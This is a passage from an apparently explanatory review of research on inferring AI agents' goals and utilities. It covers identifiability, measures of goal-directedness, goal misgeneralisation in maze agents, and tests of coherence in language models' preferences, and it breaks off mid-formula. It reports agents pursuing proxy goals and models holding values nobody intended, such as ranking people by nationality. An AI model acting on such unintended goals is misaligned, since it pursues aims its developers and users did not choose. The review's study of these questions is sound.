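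Amin and Singh's solution to experimental unidentifiability requires observations of optimal behaviour in a class of environments that covers all possible dynamics, which no observer has. Two environments were enough in our example because there were only two unknown rewards. If $a$ later led to a third end state, we would again have no evidence about that state's reward. The method also assumes that the agent pursues the same goal in every environment. A person might, but a network may have learned different habits in different environments, and then there may be no single reward that fits them all.

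### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may be unable to predict its behaviour after a distribution shift. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) hold the utility fixed and let the agent's world model vary. They represent the world model as a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that compute each variable from other variables and from unobserved factors. The model also predicts what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a particular value. The agent chooses the action that its model predicts will give the most utility.

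An agent is *grounded* if training has given it a model that correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. The observer sees these effects too. After a shift, such an agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision is better under every world model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

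The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1, and whose utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure is at either level 0 or level 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart. In training, treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%. After training, the AI will treat patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows which treatments cure each type of patient in training, and what two possible world models predict for patients on the second drug.

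| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Cured in training by | On the second drug, model 1 | On the second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | treatment 1 | treatment 1 | treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | treatment 1 | neither | treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | treatment 0 | treatment 1 | treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | treatment 1 | treatment 0 |

The models make the same predictions about everything that happens in training, and about types 1 and 4 on the second drug, because these patients already had a blood pressure of 1. Training contains no evidence about the other types on the second drug. Model 1 predicts that treatment 0 will cure 20% of patients on that drug and treatment 1 will cure 80%. Model 2 predicts 80% for treatment 0 and 40% for treatment 1. An AI with the first model will choose treatment 1 and an AI with the second will choose treatment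 0, although both have the same goal and made correct predictions throughout training.

The paper's first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when a shift fixes some variables at known values. Only training cases in which those variables already had those values provide evidence about the new situation. For all other cases, we assume the worst possible results for one decision and the best possible results for its rival. If the first decision still does better, the agent will not choose the rival. If no decision passes this test against any other, we can rule out nothing, and for any decision we can construct a suitable world model in which the agent would choose it and another in which it would not.

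In the example, 40% of patients had a blood pressure of 1. Treatment 1 cured all of them and treatment 0 cured half, which is 20% of all patients. We must allow for any outcome in the remaining 60%, so on the second drug treatment 1 could cure between 40% and 100% of patients, and treatment 0 between 20% and 80%. These ranges overlap, so we can rule out neither treatment. Suppose instead that 90% of patients had a blood pressure of 1 in training. If the patients cured in that group made up 60% of all patients under treatment 1 and 30% under treatment 0, the ranges would be 60% to 70% and 30% to 40%, and we could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

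In a case like this, where the AI knows nothing else about the patient, we can use the theorem to show when an old preference must survive a shift, but never to predict that a preference will reverse. A treatment's actual cure rate in training always lies within its range, so if one treatment's range lies wholly above another's, that treatment was already the better one in training.

Bellot and colleagues prove that experience in several environments gives tighter bounds, because fewer world models fit the data. A vague description of the shift makes prediction harder. If the AI learns only that the causes of blood pressure have changed, but not how, the data can never rule out any decision. Hospitals face this situation when they know that a new group of patients differs from the old one but don't know how.

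The bounds also widen if the AI's predictions in training are slightly inaccurate, or if it has learned a goal other than recovery as the observer measures it. Under the original assumptions, the recovery rate with treatment 1 might be up to 40 percentage points lower than with treatment 0. If the AI instead has its own standard of health, and counts at least 90% of the recovered patients as healthy, the possible disadvantage of treatment 1 in utility grows from 0.4 to 0.64. If we know nothing about how the two standards are related, it grows to 1, the largest possible value, and we can't use behaviour in training to predict behaviour after the shift. An agent that might have learned a proxy goal is therefore harder to predict than one whose goal we know, even if both have behaved identically so far.

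### Why robust agents need causal knowledge

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that makes decisions with low regret across a large enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. If its decisions are always optimal, the model must be exact for the variables that affect its utility.

The medical example shows why. Suppose the AI treats groups of patients in which a known share, chosen at random, takes the second drug. Without the drug, treatment 1 has an advantage of 20 percentage points. If model 2 is true, it has a disadvantage of 40 points among patients on the drug. For a share $q$, its overall advantage is

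$$0.2\,(1-q) - 0.4\,q,$$

which is 0 when $q$ is one third. An AI that always chooses well will use treatment 1 for groups below this share and treatment 0 for groups above it. If model 1 is true, it will use treatment 1 for every group. The point at which it switches thus reveals what it expects the drug to do, and anyone who knew its utility function could calculate the figure of −40 points from its choices. An AI that expected a different effect would switch at the wrong share and cure fewer patients than it could have.

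The policy must contain this causal information in some form, but need not store it in a separate part of the network or consult it as a planner would. The result also assumes that the agent finds out which shift has taken place, since otherwise it could not adapt its choices. The theorem applies only to robust agents, and the CoinRun agent was not robust, so the theorem gives no reason to think that this agent had learned what causes the reward.

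A robust pattern of choices also does not reveal both an AI's beliefs and its goals. Suppose an AI switches treatments when a third of its patients take the second drug. It may expect the cure rate among patients who take that drug to be 40 percentage points lower with treatment 1 than with treatment 0. Or it may expect the cure rate among them to be 60 points higher with treatment 1, but also expect treatment 1 to cause all of them a side effect that the AI considers as bad as a failure to recover. The net difference in the second case is $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$, the same as in the first, so the AI switches at the same point.

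## Measuring how well one utility function fits a policy

Every policy maximises some utility function, and many utility functions fit the same behaviour, so a perfect fit is weak evidence that an agent pursues a goal. We learn more by asking how much better a utility function predicts the agent's choices than a rival description does. If an agent takes the coin over the gem in 90 of 100 mazes, "it prefers coins" predicts its choices much better than guessing. But if the coin was on the right in exactly those 90 mazes and the gem was on the right in the other ten, "it turns right" predicts all 100 choices. Researchers have proposed several measures of this kind, which differ mainly in which rival description they use.

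### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a system from its mechanism and predicting it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Newton's laws predict a falling stone better than "it wants to reach the ground", which doesn't explain the shape of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is much easier to describe by the goal of winning than by its long list of weights.

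The method turns this into a Bayesian comparison. A *device* follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an *agent* pursues one of a list of goals and makes some proportion of mistakes. Let $M_g$ be the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agents on the list, and $M_d$ the same average over devices. If we consider the two kinds equally likely beforehand,

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

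The averaging guards against trivial fits, because a family of descriptions that could fit any behaviour must spread its probability over many behaviours and so assigns little to the one that occurred.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent family has one goal for each balloon. A device chooses its move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, so there are 24 situations and more than 100 trillion possible rules.

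Suppose the object reaches the magenta balloon in 12 steps, each of which was the only best step. For an agent with an unknown error rate $\varepsilon$, the average chance of 12 steps without a mistake is $\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{12}\,d\varepsilon = 1/13$. The magenta goal has a prior probability of 1/4, so the agent family gives this path a probability of at least 1/52. Now suppose the same 12 steps put a device in three situations, four times each, and it always made the same move in a given situation. The device family gives that move a probability of 1/4 at first, then 2/5, 3/6 and 4/7 as evidence accumulates. The product is 1/35 for each situation and about 1/43,000 for the path. The path is therefore at least 800 times more probable under the agent family than under the device family.

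The table gives the negative logarithm of each family's probability for five of the paths in the study. Lower numbers are better, and a difference of 7 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 1,100.

| What the object does | Agents | Devices | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 37.5 | 18.0 | device |
| turns whenever it meets a wall | 45.6 | 20.1 | device |
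| goes straight to the magenta balloon | 11.3 | 18.2 | agent |
| reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 72.0 | 83.5 | agent |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 144.1 | 141.6 | device, with probability 0.92 |

An agent can thus be quite inefficient and still count as an agent. In the last row, guessing each move with equal chances would score 138.6. Both families predict the random object worse than that, so the 0.92 means only that devices predict it less badly.

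The result also depends on which agents are on the list. In another run, the object changed its target partway and went to the green balloon. Agents with one fixed goal scored 92.1 and devices scored 64.5, so the object looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent family's score fell to 30.3, so the object now looked strongly like an agent, though not one with a single fixed goal.

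If we expand the list of devices to include every computer program, and give shorter programs more weight, some of the devices will themselves contain a planner and a goal. The agent description's advantage over the device description can then never exceed the length of the planner's code. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. They warn that this can make everything look like an agent, because the method doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning. They accept that the probability is relative to an observer's background knowledge and computing power.

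### The misdirected policy and the lost one

Langosco and colleagues used this comparison to define the "goal-directed" part of goal misgeneralisation, and checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were all the accessible squares and the intended goal, which could move. The paths came from scripts written to imitate each kind of success and failure, not from a trained agent.

| Scripted behaviour | Agents | Devices | Probability of being an agent |
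|---|---|---|---|
| goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| wanders after its own starting point has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The misdirected policy is as clearly an agent as the successful one, and only its low reward shows that it has the wrong goal. The lost policy moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed the one route it had memorised. Guessing 50 moves would score about 69, so the device description fits it no better than chance.

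The experiment shows that the definition separates clear-cut cases as intended, but not how it would classify a trained agent that is partly lost and partly misdirected. Langosco and colleagues say that choosing a sensible list of goals is generally hard, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

### Scoring a utility function against guessing

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a utility function by how much better it predicts a policy than uniform guessing does. They call the score *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. A utility function does not tell us how competent an agent is, so they consider every level of average utility that an agent could reach. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while otherwise being as random as possible. In a Markov decision process, these policies follow a version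 of the softmax rule with a parameter $\beta$, which runs from random choice at 0 to perfect choice at infinity. The score uses whichever value of $\beta$ predicts the observed policy $\pi$ best:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{D} \Bigl(\log \pi_{\beta}(D) - \log \tfrac{1}{n_D}\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

The sum runs over the agent's decisions $D$, and $n_D$ is the number of options at each.

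In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a short corridor with cheese at the left or right end, each equally often. It goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, so the softmax rule gives

$$P(\text{towards}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}.$$

This equals 0.8 when $\beta = \log 2$. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.50$. Guessing gives $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, so the score is 0.19. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the average log-probability is 0 and the score is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

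Rescaling the utility function or adding a constant doesn't change the score, and an agent always scores 0 for something it cannot affect. But the score grows with the number of decisions. Over ten such corridors, the 80% mouse scores 1.9, which is more than a perfect mouse scores in one corridor. We should therefore compare scores only between tasks of the same size.

A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues intended this, since reliably missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than reliably getting it. They note that policies that do worse than chance could instead get a negative score. With the unsigned score, a designer who found that a system scored high for "human welfare" would still need to check whether it was raising or lowering welfare.

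Suppose we train a mouse with the cheese always on the right, and it develops a habit of turning right. Its score depends on where we test it and on what we let the utility function rank.

| Position of the cheese in the test | Score for getting the cheese | Score for the end the mouse reaches |
|---|---|---|
| always right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| always left | 0.69, as a cheese-avoider | 0.69 |
| either end, equally often | 0 | 0.69 |

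MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour under one distribution of situations, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. They suggest that watching how a system responds to interventions might separate its real goals from ones that merely fit its behaviour.

When the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. If the class includes utilities over the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy looks perfectly goal-directed, as in Shah's construction. "Measuring Goal-Directedness" therefore recommends measuring goals over other variables, such as the states of the environment. This excludes the most trivial fits, but the mouse that turns right still scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching the right-hand end. Assuming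 that the mouse simply turns right would predict its behavior equally well, but MEG doesn't test this explanation because it compares utility functions only with guessing.

The class of utility functions considered also affects results in more realistic tests. MacDermott and colleagues computed scores in CliffWorld, a windy grid where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. When policies took more random actions, their scores fell towards 0 for every utility function. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the best policy's score for the true reward also fell, because more policies did well by chance. But its highest score across all utility functions of the state stayed high. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares fit its behaviour better than the true reward did.

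A system may also score highly for something that is only a means to its goal. Suppose a rat can affect whether food arrives only through a lever. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the rat's score for the lever's position, using the best utility function over positions, is at least as high as its score for food. We can't tell from these scores whether the rat wants the food or just wants the lever down.

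### Comparing policies by how they could have arisen

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid naming a goal altogether. They ask whether a policy is more likely to come from picking a reward function at random and nearly maximising it, or from picking a policy at random:

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward, nearly maximised})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})}.$$

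These probabilities are hard to calculate, so they train a classifier on labelled policies of both kinds. If it gives a policy an 80% chance of having come from a reward function, the ratio is $0.8/0.2 = 4$. A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which only a few states or transitions provide, because maximising them should require an agent to look further ahead.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions, in which an agent could always stay where it was. They solved half of them for a randomly chosen reward and gave the other half random policies. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether a policy stayed put, followed by how many other states it could reach. These features make the measure easy to compute, but an agent whose only goal was to stay still would probably score low.

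They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some models learned from every word fragment of an answer, and others from one fragment chosen at random. A classifier could use the models' internal activity to tell which way they had been trained, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. But learning from one random fragment is only loosely analogous to pursuing a distant reward, so this result is weak evidence of a goal.

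### One score per object

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, which Jason Brown and Edward Young published in May 2026, tests a utility function over objects on a much larger group of trained agents. Each agent learned to find an object in randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. An episode ended after 200 steps if the agent had not reached the object. The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

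Brown and Young first trained twelve agents on one object each. They then trained copies of every agent on each of the eight red and black objects, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training and 108 agents in all. For the tests, they added the color green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran every agent through 100 mazes for each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if either.

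Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently, because their training mazes contained only one object. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$, using the Elo system for rating chess players:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means the agent chooses A 64% of the time. The rule excludes many patterns of choice. For example, if an agent chooses a red cross over a blue ring at odds of 3 to 1, and the ring over a black plus at 2 to 1, it must choose the cross over the plus at 6 to 1. An agent whose choices form a cycle, like the one in the three mazes, would fit badly.

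For each agent, they fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This average covers 298 agents, including an additional 190 whose training mazes sometimes contained a distracting object. It excludes pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points.

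This is good evidence that a stable ranking summarises what these agents do on average. It is weaker evidence that they value the objects, because a score might also reflect how easily an agent recognises an object. For example, black was the weakest feature, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

#### What training leaves behind

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, and the cross was the strongest feature. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. In Langosco's maze with the yellow gem, colour also had more influence than shape.

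Agents kept their goals from the first stage after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly pursued blue things and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. If both goals shared a feature, the second stage made the agent value that feature more, and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

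Reversing the two stages could considerably change an agent's final preferences when the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they did not. Someone who saw only the last stage of training would therefore miss some of what determines an agent's choices elsewhere.

### Predicting the scores from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict preferences without testing the agent. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, $w$, and simulates how training would change them. An object's value is

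$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $\phi$ lists the object's colour and shape, and the *saliency matrix* $S$ sets how strongly each feature registers and how far agents confuse it with others. The model gives the agent a probability $p = e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$ of reaching a single object. In each simulated stage, it adjusts $w$ by gradient ascent to increase

$$J = p + \tau\,h(p).$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is a bonus for randomness, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of the outcome and $\tau$ is the bonus's weight. Without distracting objects, the gradient becomes 0 when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$, so training raises the value to that level and no further. With the fitted $\tau$ of 0.698, that level is 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal about 81% of the time.

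In a simplified version, agents register every feature equally and confuse none of them, all values start at 0, and training stops when the goal is worth 2. Training on a red diamond then gives 1 to "red" and 1 to "diamond". A red cross is already worth 1 because it is red, so a second stage of training on the red cross adds only 1 more, half to "red" and half to "cross".

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
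|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These few additions reproduce the main findings: old values persist, a shared feature gains value at the expense of the new feature, and order matters only when the goals share a feature. The fitted saliencies also explain the difference between the single-stage agents. About two thirds of a red cross's value goes to "cross", but slightly more than half of a red diamond's goes to "red".

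Brown and Young used the KL divergence to measure how far predicted frequencies were from observed ones. The divergence is 0 for a perfect prediction. The table shows the average divergence for several descriptions of the same 298 agents.

| Description | Numbers fitted | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| equal chances for each object and for neither | 0 | 0.368 |
| latent model, last stage of training only | 57 | 0.204 |
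| latent model, ignoring the order of stages | 57 | 0.153 |
| latent model, full training history | 57 | 0.151 |
| separate feature scores for each agent | 2,980 | 0.125 |
| separate object scores for each agent | 7,152 | 0.092 |

The last two rows use scores fitted to the agents' choices, whereas the latent models predict those choices from training. Using one score per object gives a loss about three quarters lower than guessing. The full latent model's loss is nearly 60% lower than guessing, using 57 numbers for all the agents together. Leaving out the first stage raises the loss a lot, but ignoring the order raises it very little. Order effects can be large for particular pairs of goals, but they account for little of the overall variation.

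The model also worked for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. When Brown and Young fitted it only to single-stage agents, its loss on two-stage agents was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing. But the evidence comes from one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Each sequence of goals generally had only one training run, so some differences between agents may be due to chance.

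### What two-object mazes leave untested

Each test maze contained two objects, so no experiment checked whether the scores predict choices among three. If an agent chooses a cross over a ring at odds of 2 to 1, and over a plus at the same odds, the scores imply that it would choose the cross half the time when all three are present. It might not, because its choice could depend on which options are available, as that of Sen's dinner guest did, or because the extra object could distract it.

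The agents never faced known risks either. An agent that reaches a cross in 90% of mazes and a ring in 10% reliably prefers the cross, but we can't infer from this whether it would give up a certain ring for an even chance of a cross. We could infer that from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, which are derived from choices between lotteries. An Elo gap measures how consistently an agent chooses one object over another, which need not match how much risk it would accept to get the object it prefers.

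Distance and dynamics raise a similar problem. The objects were placed at random, so each score averages over near and far ones. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied was more likely to go for cheese when it was nearby, and such an agent could have a stable average ranking while often passing up its favourite. The tests also didn't include slippery floors, moving objects or routes of varying difficulty, which could show whether the agents trade off an object's value against the difficulty of reaching it.

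The scores mispredicted about a tenth of held-out pairs. Some of these errors must be noise. If an agent has no preference between two objects and reaches one of them in every episode, chance alone will produce a gap of at least 10 points in about 37% of samples of 100 episodes. Such a pair would count as a clear preference, even though no score could predict its direction more than half the time.

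However, noise cannot explain most of the misfit in the frequencies. With 100 episodes and three possible results, the true probabilities would leave an average loss of about 0.01, while separate object scores leave 0.092. Some of the difference may come from agents getting stuck, which the model counts as choosing neither object and which may depend more on the maze than on the objects in it. The rest could come from circular preferences, or from pairs in which one object changes how the agent responds to the other. Counting cycles among the 24 objects and repeating the tests in the same mazes with the objects swapped would help distinguish these explanations.

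## Whether language models' preferences are consistent and guide their behaviour

Brown and Young had to run each agent through thousands of mazes to find out which objects it preferred. With a language model, an experimenter only has to describe the outcomes to be compared, so they can include ones the model will never encounter, such as a fall in world poverty and the gift of a horse. A utility function fitted to the model's answers is called an *elicited utility*. Like the maze agents' scores, it often predicts new choices of the same kind well. It is less clear whether the answers stay consistent when the outcomes or the questions change, and whether the model acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

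### From forced choices to a utility function

A typical prompt describes two states of the world, asks which one the language model would prefer, and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. Experimenters can present each pair in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option cancels out. They then fit a *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as varying from one choice to the next around a mean $\mu$, with a variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing A over B is

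$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Suppose A has a mean of 1.0, B has a mean of 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.32. The fraction is then $0.8/0.8 = 1$, and the language model should choose A 84% of the time. As with the Elo scores, a gap in utility measures how reliably the model chooses one outcome over another.

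Experimenters test the fit on held-out pairs, as Brown and Young did with their agents. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The outcomes were political policies and lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The average accuracy was 0.944, and the lowest for any model and type of outcome was 0.889. Some of this accuracy may come from the simple rule that saving more lives is better. That rule would predict many of the choices, because an outcome such as "60 giant pandas are saved from dying" combines a group with a number.

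Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced this way of measuring a language model's values in *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), using 510 outcomes in 30 categories. The central claim of *Utility Engineering*, as summarised in *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), is that models' preferences are transitive, are stable when the questions are repeated, and can be represented by a utility function, and that they become more coherent as models get larger and more capable. Mazeika's team tested whether the preferences were transitive, agreed with expected utility, and implied consistent rates of exchange between goods. Models have also given some rankings that no developer intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. If the claim is right, models will increasingly resemble the agents of decision theory as they grow, possibly with goals that nobody chose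 for them.

### Improving an outcome by degrees

A model that prefers one outcome to another should normally also prefer an improved version of the first outcome to the second. Ajayi and colleagues built a test of this from a subset of Mazeika's outcomes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a "ladder" of seven versions for each outcome, with three worse and three better than the original. A ladder about a recession might run from a deep, lasting slump to a barely noticeable slowdown. People revised 35 of the 146 ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked whether each ladder had a clear order. The team kept the 100 that passed.

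They then had the models compare every version with 30 fixed outcomes from outside the ladder, asking each question 20 times. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed outcome gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the versions improve. Each model produced 3,000 curves. Averaged over 16 configurations of language models, only 59.5% of the curves met this condition. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

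These answers can form a cycle. For example, a model might prefer the fifth version of an outcome to the fourth, the fourth to some fixed outcome, and that fixed outcome to the fifth. No utility function over the outcomes fits these preferences, just as none fits the choices in the three mazes.

The test is strict because a curve fails if any of its six steps goes down, even slightly. If each step independently had a 92% chance of not going down, only 61% of curves would pass. Chance variation could cause some of the dips, but Ajayi and colleagues found that the models usually answered decisively, with win rates near 0 or 1, so many of the reversals are firm changes of answer. They suggest that the models may be responding differently to the way each comparison is framed.

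The table shows how often curves passed for five of the models, and how often a statistical test found a significant trend along the ladder.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Significant trend, off | Significant trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
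| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, the mid-sized model passed more often than the largest. Ministral, with 3 billion parameters, scored 58.2% without reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. These results are evidence against a simple link between scale and coherence. They do not refute Mazeika's finding, because the tests measure different things and because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

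Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more than scale does. It helped the GPT-5.4 family a great deal, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. One weakness of the pass rate as a measure of coherence is that a flat curve passes because it never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but it also had notably flat average curves and the fewest significant trends, so part of its score may come from responding little to the ladders. Similarly, reasoning raised the pass rate in the GPT-5.4 family but made significant trends rarer. But a flat curve need not be a fault. If a model prefers any recovery of an endangered species to all 30 fixed outcomes, the recovery would win every comparison at every step, and the curve would be flat.

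Pass rates also varied with the subject. With reasoning on, they averaged 89% for ladders about life and species and 39% for those about personal freedom. The team suggests that training text contains more disagreement about personal freedom, and that the models reproduce it. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

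### How a good fit can hide disorder

A utility function can predict over 90% of held-out choices even if the model has no consistent preferences between similar outcomes. Suppose a model ranks 100 outcomes. When offered two of them, it chooses the higher-ranked one if they are more than five places apart, and otherwise chooses at random. Of the 4,950 pairs, only 485 are within five places of each other. A utility function that captured the ranking would predict the other 4,465 correctly, along with about half of the close ones, for an accuracy of 95%. The accuracy is high because most randomly chosen pairs are far apart in the ranking, so it doesn't show that the model has consistent preferences between the neighbouring outcomes that make up a ladder.

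Ajayi and colleagues demonstrate the same thing with their own data. They fitted a simple regression that predicts a choice from the position on the ladder and the identity of the fixed outcome. They scored it on held-out comparisons by how often the regression gave a higher probability to a random trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome than to a random trial in which the model did not. It scored 91.8% on average, against 66.4% when they shuffled the positions on the ladder. The models therefore respond to improvements in an outcome in the right direction overall, with local reversals that barely affect an average.

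Held-out pairs also use the same question format as the pairs used to fit the utility function. If a model's answers depended on the format, a function fitted to one format could predict new answers in that format perfectly and still fail to predict answers in another.

### Putting a price on preferences

A forced choice shows only which of two outcomes a model ranks higher. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the size of a preference is also consistent. They gave six language models a description of a person's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. For some questions, the models had to state the most the person would pay for an item. For others, they were given two items with prices and had to state how much the second item's price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

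If money has a constant value, an offer is worth the item's value minus its price, and answers to the two kinds of question have to agree. Suppose a model's answers put the most the person would pay at \$300 for a flight listed at \$220, and at \$400 for one listed at \$360. The first offer is then worth \$80 and the second \$40, so the second flight would have to become \$40 cheaper to match the first. If the model's answer is instead \$100, no pair of values for the flights fits all three answers. The closest fit is \$320 and \$380, which leaves every answer off by \$20.

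Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and tested whether one value per item could reproduce the average answers. They ran the test separately for each of the nine combinations of three kinds of item and three descriptions of a person. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B failed in all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. Qwen was probably no more consistent than the others, because its misfit was the largest of the six for flights and hotels. Its answers may have varied too much for the test to detect every failure.

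Even with the best possible values, the typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. An error of a few per cent might not matter to a traveller. The values from the two kinds of question differed significantly in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 12.5%. A utility function can therefore predict most of a model's choices between offers and still be wrong about how much the model prefers one to the other.

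The result is limited evidence about a language model's own values. The models were estimating what somebody else would pay, so an inconsistency may come from how they estimated that person's values. People's stated prices also shift with the wording of a question, and Ford and colleagues did not test whether people would answer these items more consistently. The finding matters most for software that asks a language model for such estimates and then optimises a utility function fitted to them, because the recommendation can depend on which question the designer chose.

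### Stated principles and actual decisions

Researchers can also learn what a model prefers by asking it for a general principle. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' stated principles with their choices in concrete scenarios. They wrote 23 general questions on topics such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas, each with several scenarios in which the principle applied. They measured the gap between the probability that a model endorses a principle and the probability that its choices follow that principle. A model that endorses a principle in nine of ten phrasings and follows it in half of the scenarios would have a gap of 0.4. The average gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

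Some of these gaps are not inconsistencies. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but one of its scenarios involves sacrificing two. A model that answers yes to the first and no to the second may be taking into account the number of lives sacrificed. Another question is whether *people* put looks above money when choosing a partner, but in the scenario the model must choose a partner while playing a character. The model can believe that people have this preference without sharing it. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that small changes in context alter models' choices than that models violate principles they hold.

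Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, made a tighter comparison by asking for preferences in the same terms as the decisions. Their models read a patient's details and then diagnosed an illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. In a separate prompt, the models estimated the probability $p$ that the patient was ill. The expected costs of the three actions are

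$$\text{diagnose: } c_{FP}(1-p), \qquad \text{rule out: } c_{FN}\,p, \qquad \text{defer: } c_{\text{defer}},$$

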